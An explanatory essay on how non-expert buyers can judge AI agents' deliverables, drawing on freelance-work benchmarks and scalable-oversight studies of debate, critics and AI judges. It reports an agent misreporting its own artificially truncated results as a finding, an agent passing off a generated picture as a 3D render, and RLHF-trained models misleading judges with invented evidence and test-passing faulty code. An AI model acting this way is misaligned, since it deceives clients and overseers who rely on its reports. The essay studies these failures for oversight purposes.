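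The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose human deliverable was good enough for a reasonable client to accept. The human work it uses for comparison therefore never fails, though a freelancer whom a client picks from a list can fail. A buyer choosing between an AI agent and a freelancer needs to know how often each fails, and the benchmark measures only the agent's failure rate.

### How evaluators decide

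An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's version, which serves as the reference deliverable, and then examines the AI's version. The evaluator gives a written reason and one of three ratings:

1. The AI's version does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
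3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the reference.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Evaluators were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each comparison and took 11 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

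The evaluators were trained to judge as a client would and to set aside personal taste. They had to forgive the AI for small mistakes and unimportant omissions if the professional's work had similar ones. They also learned the common faults of AI work, such as nonsense text in pictures and objects that change shape from one view to the next. An ordinary buyer could learn these faults in a few minutes.

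Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a deliverable could meet the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. For example, an advertisement can contain the right logo, slogan and discount code but look amateurish.

Checklists are more useful for facts. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI agents 70 consulting tasks, some with deliberate traps in the source documents, such as tables in different units. Former consultants scored each report, which also had to pass about 15 yes-or-no checks on average. The checks prevented a report with false figures from scoring well because it looked professional. Only 13% to 16% of the reports met both standards. A lay buyer can also combine the two methods, using a checklist for anything that is either right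 or wrong and an overall judgement for the rest.

### How reliable the verdicts are

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because almost all the early AI deliverables were bad, and evaluators who rejected nearly all of them would agree on most of them. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

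The evaluators were clearly not choosing at random. Random choices would have led a majority of three to accept only about 0.3% of deliverables, but the acceptance rates for the first six agents ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%. Close calls were harder. When evaluators had to choose which of two AI deliverables was nearer to what the client wanted, or call it a tie, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work improves.

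The researchers also checked for wrong verdicts. They re-examined every AI deliverable that evaluators had accepted, to catch false acceptances. Two of them also reviewed a random deliverable from each of 50 projects for false rejections and found no mistakes, so they concluded with 95% confidence that evaluators had wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of all deliverables.

That limit is more than twice the best agent's score of 2.5%, so the check could have missed most of the sound deliverables. The false rejection rate, the share of sound deliverables that were rejected, is even less certain. If about 2% of deliverables were sound, a random sample of 50 would contain about one.

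### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a post by the nonprofit that developed the benchmark with the data company Scale AI, reports how the scores have risen. The last column is calculated from the rates:

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best agent in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
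| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covers only the 218 projects evaluated before the US government restricted access to the model.

Part of the increase comes from giving the agents more resources. The first agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and some had only an hour. The newest three had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored only about 4% even though it already had more time and software than the first agents, so the models themselves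 have probably improved a lot.

If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, counting the failed attempts, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. Fable 5's actual cost per acceptable deliverable is lower because many projects cost less than the limit, but that excludes the cost of identifying which deliverables are acceptable.

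Buyers also can't assume that small jobs are safe to give to an AI. Agents were no less successful at jobs that took professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, and finished some longer coding jobs in minutes.

Fable 5 led the public leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested those two models on tasks from their own research institute, Epoch AI. On average, each model met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for changes.

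In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader who didn't know about the limit might have believed it.

Epoch's result is partly due to its choice of tasks, because it had removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including newer ones, met Epoch's standard.

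### Would real clients accept more?

Clients without expertise could have spotted most of the AI agents' early failures. Mazeika and colleagues analyzed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, damaged or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. According to Scale AI, another was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring, but it ignored the picture and sent two new images of rings that didn't match each other.

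Faults like these may become rarer, leaving the ones that lay clients miss. In a similar project in 2026, Fable 5 produced a much better ring, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. A client who saw only the picture might have been happy with it until a jeweller pointed out the flaw.

The evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a professional's version of the same job, which shows what a complete delivery contains and so makes omissions easier to notice. Real buyers can't make this comparison, because a buyer who already had the professional's version wouldn't need the AI's.

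A buyer with a series of similar jobs can pay a professional for the first and use it as a reference for the rest. If the shop owner wants a new window poster every month, she could hire a designer for January's, then check that the AI's February file is as sharp when enlarged, has the same margins for printing and lets her edit the text. This wouldn't work as well for her sales forecast, because she can't tell from last winter's correct figures what this winter's should be.

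Price is another reason real clients may accept work that the evaluators would reject. A client might take a slightly worse poster for $2 instead of $200, but the evaluators' scale has no rating for work that is worse than the reference and still good enough. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether evaluators judge work as customers with money at stake would or go by superficial features.

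On the other hand, real clients may reject work that an evaluator would accept. They have their own tastes and know things that aren't in the brief, such as that a nearby competitor already uses the same shade of green.

Suppose that 16 of every 100 deliverables are sound, roughly as with Fable 5, and that a lay client accepts 14 of the sound ones and 21 of the 84 flawed ones. Her acceptance rate is then 35%, more than twice the automation rate, but 60% of the work she accepts has flaws she missed. Her acceptance figures, 14 and 21, are invented. Researchers could measure the real ones by showing the existing deliverables, without the reference, to people who buy such work and comparing their decisions with the evaluators'.

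### Work without a conversation

The benchmark leaves out co-production almost entirely. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed contact with the client, made sure every brief and set of input files was complete, and told the agents not to ask questions. The professionals who had done the work supplied the briefs, so a lay buyer's difficulty in explaining what she needs never arises.

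Real projects could go better or worse than the benchmark suggests, because contact with the client can clear up misunderstandings early or disrupt the work, as it did at HealthCare.gov.

The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that evaluators couldn't judge on the spot, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that its viewing platform couldn't display, such as the hidden parts of a web service. The remaining work is mostly work that people can see or hear, so the benchmark covers few of the qualities that a buyer learns about only through use, or never learns about. Many writing jobs are missing because AI systems could already do them.

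### The bathroom in the picture

In one architecture project, the client's judgment of the work depends heavily on which file they open. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

A designer normally makes such pictures from a 3D model. She draws the room to its measured size, adds the fittings and materials, and has software calculate what a camera in the room would see. The result is called a render, and its proportions come from the model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had used an image generator to make it. Its 3D model was a malformed shape without surface materials.

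The generated picture shows a plausible bathroom, but it might not fit in the client's apartment. She might buy a bath that looks right in the picture but is 10 centimetres too long for the wall.

| File | What a lay client sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the bathroom | An attractive room | Whether she likes the style |
| Floor plan | Lines and measurements | Whether the sizes match her own tape measure |
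| 3D model | A file her computer may not open | Whether the room in the picture was ever designed |

The problem is visible in the 3D model, the file a lay client is most likely to ignore. She doesn't need design software, because free viewers can open common 3D formats and let her turn the model around to check for the door, the window and the toilet. If the model is a bare grey lump and the picture shows tiles and a mirror, the picture didn't come from that model.

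She can also compare several pictures of the same design. Mazeika and colleagues print a brief, apparently from this project, that requires at least three views of each bathroom option, including one from above. Pictures made from a single 3D model will show the window in the same place, while separately generated ones may not. If she has only one picture, she can ask for another from the opposite corner.

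The same brief asks for the 3D source files, which the evaluators could inspect. A client who orders only the pictures won't have these files. They are worth requesting even if she can't use them herself, because a builder or another designer can. However, a sound 3D model doesn't prove that the plumbing will work.

### An AI judge that was too generous

Paying people to evaluate every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them. It built an AI judge that opens both versions in real programs, inspects them as a client would and decides whether the AI's version is acceptable. The developers adjusted how strict it was on four older models until it accepted about the same share of their work as the human evaluators had. Then they gave it the work of two newer models:

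| | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The adjustment made the judge accept the right number of older deliverables, but it could not ensure that the judge accepted the right ones, or for the right reasons. A judge that relies on appearance can seem accurate as long as bad work also looks bad. When newer models produce better-looking work, such a judge passes more of it, whether or not the hidden faults are gone.

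The developers think the judge fails because evaluating a deliverable takes the same skills as making it. To catch the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and examine the shape. AI agents are still weak at operating such programs, so the judge is likely to miss the faults that agents leave in their work. Human buyers may also miss faults if they learned to recognise bad AI work from older, cruder examples.

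The table also shows that the judge's approval is weak evidence that a deliverable is acceptable. Out of 240 projects, the judge would have accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, people rejected the other 28, so at most 35% of the deliverables it approved were acceptable. For Opus 4.8, the share is at most 44% (20 of 45).

This could happen even if the judge rarely accepts flawed work. If it accepted all 15 sound deliverables, it wrongly passed 28 of the 225 flawed ones, a false acceptance rate of only 12%. But because so many deliverables were flawed, its wrong approvals outnumbered its correct ones. A buyer can't interpret an AI's approval without some idea of how often the supplier's work is good.

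The judge was better at comparisons. Its ranking of the models closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, although the test seems to have covered only about six models. The judge is therefore useful for tracking which models are improving. A buyer might also use an AI to choose the better of two drafts, but this is harder than ranking models over hundreds of projects, where individual mistakes average out. Even if the AI chooses correctly, both drafts may be unacceptable.

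### A critic before delivery

AI feedback can still be useful before the client sees anything. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and seldom examined it critically, so it added a second agent as a critic. The process has four steps:

1. The worker agent produces a draft.
2. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would.
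3. The worker revises the draft in response to the critic's objections.
4. They repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

The Center for AI Safety says this improves the results but doesn't say by how much. The newest scores include the critic, so they don't show how the models would have done without it.

The critic's task is easier than the judge's in one respect, because it can help by finding a single real fault, such as a missing file, even if it misses three others. Its approval is less informative, because it may share the judge's blind spots. The worker also keeps revising until the critic raises no more objections, so the remaining faults are ones the critic didn't detect or didn't object to. The finished work may be better than the first draft and also harder for a lay buyer to fault.

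A buyer can try this herself by opening a new session with an AI system and giving it the brief and the delivered files, but not the first agent's account of how well the work went. She can ask what a demanding client would reject and request a screenshot or page number for each fault so that she can check it. She then sees the critic's objections and can judge at least some of them, whereas in the loop they go only to the worker agent.

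### Blind comparisons by experts

OpenAI's GDPval, another benchmark, concentrates on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a quote for medical equipment and a report on an insurance claim. Experts wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts then compare a professional's version with an AI's and choose the better one or call it a tie. According to Asthana and colleagues, these experts aren't told which version is the AI's.

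Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version the professional produced, because it is labelled as the reference. Hiding who or what produced each version would remove any prejudice for or against AI. It would also make the evaluators less like buyers, who usually know who or what did the work and can look for the faults typical of that supplier.

Brand and Burnham report that in February 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting matched or beat the professional in 71% of GDPval tasks. At a medium setting, the same model completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference in settings explains little of this gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of video, design and 3D work. Each GDPval task also comes with all the information the AI needs. Neither benchmark allows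 the AI to ask questions.

They also measure different things. An expert may prefer the AI's report to the professional's and still want corrections before sending either to a client. Even when the experts judge the quality of the work correctly, their verdicts don't show whether a buyer outside the occupation could have done so.

GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. OpenAI says the grader can't fully replace the experts. This is a much smaller problem than the Remote Labor Index judge had, perhaps because a text or spreadsheet is easier for an AI to inspect than a 3D model. But a grader that is accurate on average can still be too generous to a new model, so the grader's developers need to keep comparing its grades with people's.

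OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than its predecessor. OpenAI runs the test and sells the model, so the claim needs outside confirmation.

### Agents paired with human experts

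Upwork has studied what happens when human experts work with AI agents. This is closer to real freelance work than a single attempt without questions, because the expert can ask the agent to fix its mistakes. But the expert also supplies judgement that a lay client lacks. If an agent succeeds after an architect has criticised its drafts, the shop owner can't expect the same result from her own comments. A study of how much her feedback helps would have to compare agents that get comments from an expert, from a lay client and from no one, and the evaluators would have to judge the results without knowing who had commented.

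Upwork also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it earns money when clients hire freelancers through its platform. A finding that agents need human experts supports that business, while AI companies benefit from evidence that agents can work alone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that clients are still willing to pay people for this work, but it doesn't show that they can judge its quality.

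## Experiments in which non-experts supervise a more capable model

To measure how well buyers judge work, researchers need an independent way to know which deliverables were flawed. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are, therefore test participants on work that the participants can't judge but someone else can.

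### A model between two groups of people

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design, which Cotra proposed in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model with some aid, such as a chat window or a second model that criticises the first. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts then judge the result, or the researchers compare it with answers they already knew.

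The experts contribute nothing until the end, so they can't be the reason the non-experts do well. To measure how much an aid helps, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't. They also need the model's score when it works alone, because a person who copies every answer from a good model will score well without judging anything.

Bowman and colleagues simply let participants chat with the model for help. Five people answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another five had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. The researchers dropped one person from each group because those two did so well without help that they hardly counted as non-experts.

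| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than either the model alone or people alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, which raises the score without anyone spotting an error. This strategy only works while people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming rare for exam questions.

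Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier than it would be in real life by revealing the right answer after each question. Even so, when the four people's combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions.

### Training a model on people's approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements to make a model more likely to produce answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to catch.

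In one experiment, researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the text in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from a model before or after its training.

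| Task, and what the training rewarded | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted approval from people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at either task, yet people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model didn't face a harder set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

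In the programming task, it is possible to follow how this happened:

1. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 tests on average, all of them simple.
2. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the task.
3. A program that handled simple cases and failed on hard ones earned the same reward as a correct program, so training encouraged both.
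4. New judges wrote simple tests of their own, the faulty programs passed them, and the judges accepted the programs.

The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, which led judges to rely more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. But it passed every test the judges wrote, while the untrained model's program often failed the first.

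On the reading questions, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One argument presented made-up statistics as quotations from the text. A judge agreed with the argument because the "statement and statistics" supported it, although the judge could have checked them against the text.

Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models improved at the tasks and their remaining errors fooled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. A buyer who always runs the same few checks could be misled in a similar way if the supplier learns what they are.

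Wen and colleagues note that they studied only two kinds of task, asked only whether each piece of work was right or wrong, and used judges with relevant experience. Lay judges might do worse. Both models were also very small by current standards, and the reward in the programming task only imitated human approval. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in the models people use today.

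### Debate in front of a judge who cannot read the source

One way to help the judge is debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a person who knows less than either decides between them. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is attentive.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in all the roles, because AI models were then weak debaters. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story. The judge hadn't, and saw only a question about it with two possible answers. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the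 story.

The judge could pay a small penalty for another round or stop and give a probability for each answer. The score was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigned a probability of 80% to the right answer scored −0.32 before the penalty, and one who assigned it 20% scored −2.32. Under this rule, judges score best by reporting their true beliefs and stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

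For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, a setup researchers call "consultancy". Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

An insurance policy shows how quotations help. Suppose a burst pipe ruins coats in the shop owner's basement, and she wants to know whether her 60-page policy covers them. Two AI models read the policy and argue for opposite answers, and a program confirms that every quotation is genuine. The model arguing that she is covered quotes the promise to pay for "stock damaged by water escaping from pipes". The other model quotes a condition from twenty pages later: "Stock kept below ground must stand at least 15 cm above the floor." She can see without knowing insurance law that the condition limits the promise, and she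 knows the boxes of coats stood on the floor, so she concludes that the policy doesn't cover them.

Now suppose a schedule at the back exempts shops with a water alarm, and she has one. If the model on the "covered" side misses the exemption, she will reach the wrong answer even though both quotations are genuine. Software can confirm that a sentence is in the policy, but it can't rule out that another part of the policy changes its effect.

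Michael and colleagues found that this kind of failure was common. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. The shop owner could guard against both by asking each side for exceptions before she decides. She has less protection with a single adviser, because 52% of the errors in single-adviser sessions came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

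When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate worked no better than a single adviser. Debate did better with later models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Recchia and colleagues note that in the same 2024 paper a stronger single adviser had the opposite effect, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

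*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges instead of people. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it was not clearly better than letting the judge answer without help or access to the article. According to the paper, a single adviser is easy to beat when it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

### Critics, and answers that are easier to check

A buyer usually has one deliverable to judge, not two opposing answers. Critique suits this situation better, because a model only has to point out possible faults for a person to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries of texts. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

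*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) highlights another of their findings, that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether critique keeps up as models improve depends on which grows faster, their skill as critics or the difficulty of criticising their work.

In 2024, OpenAI applied the method to computer code with a model called CriticGPT, which found more bugs than paid human reviewers did but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. But these reviewers could read code, which helps in telling real bugs from invented ones. A lay buyer gets more from criticisms she can check herself, such as a claim about returned coats that she can compare with her till records.

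Recchia and colleagues tested a related aid in which the model suggested what to look up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer. For each wrong answer, experts had confirmed that at least one question on the list was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

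The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Both groups could have done as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4, and saved about 16 hours each. Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. A non-expert can use a list of questions to find the right page but still has to understand it.

Another approach makes the work itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model played two roles. In one, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted, and in the other, for wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model. These wrong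 solutions made the smaller model harder to fool as training went on.

People with little time then judged solutions from different stages of the training. As training progressed, they judged the solutions meant to be correct more accurately and the ones meant to deceive less accurately. Unlike in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the helpful role was rewarded only for solutions that were both correct and convincing. This kind of training needs problems with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, so it wouldn't work for a forecast of next winter's coat sales.

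### Human judges and newer models

Two later experiments tested AI debate on people who already had opinions about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of GPT-4o debated the claims in three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

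Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Neither side had a hidden text to quote from, so the judges had to weigh the arguments themselves.

| Experiment | Aid | Right before | Right after |
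|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |

In both experiments, people improved after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right. The difference between those rates was too small to make the adviser useful overall.

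Judges who heard only one adviser also became badly overconfident. Their average Brier score, the measure used earlier for missile forecasts, was 0.335. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. After debates, judges scored 0.231, only slightly better than answering "50%" every time.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the larger gain was in the debate group, whose judges went from 41% correct to 58%. Because they began below chance, they would have improved to about 50% if the debate had merely made them forget what they believed. The published percentages suggest that this group had 92 people, and a group of that size guessing at random would score 58% or more about one time in eleven. Another group read the same kind of debates before discussing them, and 63% were right before the discussion began. Chance is unlikely to explain the two groups' results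 together, so debate probably did help, but about four people in ten still had the wrong answer.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues took votes within small groups and gave confident members more weight, the share of correct decisions rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Four friends of the shop owner might therefore help her more if each read the arguments and wrote down a verdict without talking it over first.

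Judges' confidence was also a guide to whether they were right. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A buyer could act on her own verdict when she feels that sure and hire an expert otherwise, but she would then need the expert most of the time.

Debate may help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker player oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger player improved.

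### When accepting everything is hard to beat

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a buyer who decides whether to accept an AI agent's answer is in the position of the judge with one adviser. Unlike the judge's adviser, though, hers isn't designed to be wrong half the time. If it is right 75% of the time, she can match that by accepting every answer, so an aid improves her accuracy only if it helps her do better than 75%.

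Recchia and colleagues tested this in another experiment. They gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and told them that the chatbot, an early version of GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four correctly. People questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked, then gave their own answers. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot's original answers.

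The published figures make it possible to work out roughly what went wrong:

| | Chatbot's answer was wrong | Chatbot's answer was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person ended up agreeing | 120 | 473 | 593 |
| Person ended up disagreeing | 72 | 103 | 175 |
| Total | 192 | 576 | 768 |

People accepted about 62% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones. Because most answers were right, they rejected more right answers than wrong ones, and their accuracy fell.

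For a buyer, though, the two mistakes rarely cost the same. These people rejected 103 right answers to avoid 72 wrong ones, so their checking would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer cost at least 1.4 times as much as rejecting a right one. In the example from the first section, a flawed forecast cost the shop owner $1,000 and rejecting a sound one cost $200, a ratio of 5, so she would gain from this kind of checking even though it makes her less accurate.

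Not all of the 72 corrections reflected skilled investigation. In 20 conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These methods may not work on a newer model that makes the same mistake consistently.

Half of the 192 people read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which amounts to a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments did clearly better. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. If it holds, reading both arguments is most useful for work where the AI often fails or where a missed error has serious consequences.

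Some people knew they could earn a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their way of questioning became much more accurate, but they did not do detectably better than those who didn't know.

### Set questions and open commissions

Nearly all these experiments use questions with two or four possible answers, one of which is right. A commissioned sales forecast, by contrast, contains dozens of decisions, several versions of it could be acceptable, and the buyer has no wrong alternative to compare it with. People who can choose correctly between two answers about a story may not be able to judge a nine-page report.

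Bowman and colleagues accept much of this. They call their setting relatively unrealistic and say that their results don't justify relying on chat to supervise more capable systems. They chose multiple-choice questions because the known answers let them check a person's judgment immediately, without paying an expert to examine every case. They plan to find promising aids in this simple setting and then remove the simplifications. In the full version of sandwiching, experts assess the finished work, so the method doesn't require a single right answer.

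*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to product requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. The user knows what she wants but can't express all of it or reliably check the result. The paper measures success by how well the document reflects her intentions. Her position is much like that of the shop owner ordering her stock program.

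*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to an ordinary purchase in another way, because its judge sees a problem, one proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. The judge's decision is something like a buyer's choice to accept or refuse the work.

A buyer can also turn part of an open-ended commission into specific questions. The shop owner could have two models use the till records and the agent's log to argue about whether the forecast treated the month the shop was closed for repairs as a fall in demand. She can follow the argument because she knows when the shop was closed. But this helps only with faults that she or a critic thinks to ask about.

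To test the aids on work like hers, a statistician could plant one serious error in each of 20 forecasts and leave another 20 sound. Three groups of shop owners would accept or refuse each forecast, one after reading a debate, one after reading a list of criticisms and one with nothing extra. They shouldn't know how many forecasts are flawed, and the flaws should include omissions as well as wrong steps. The researchers could compare how often each group accepted flawed forecasts and refused sound ones.
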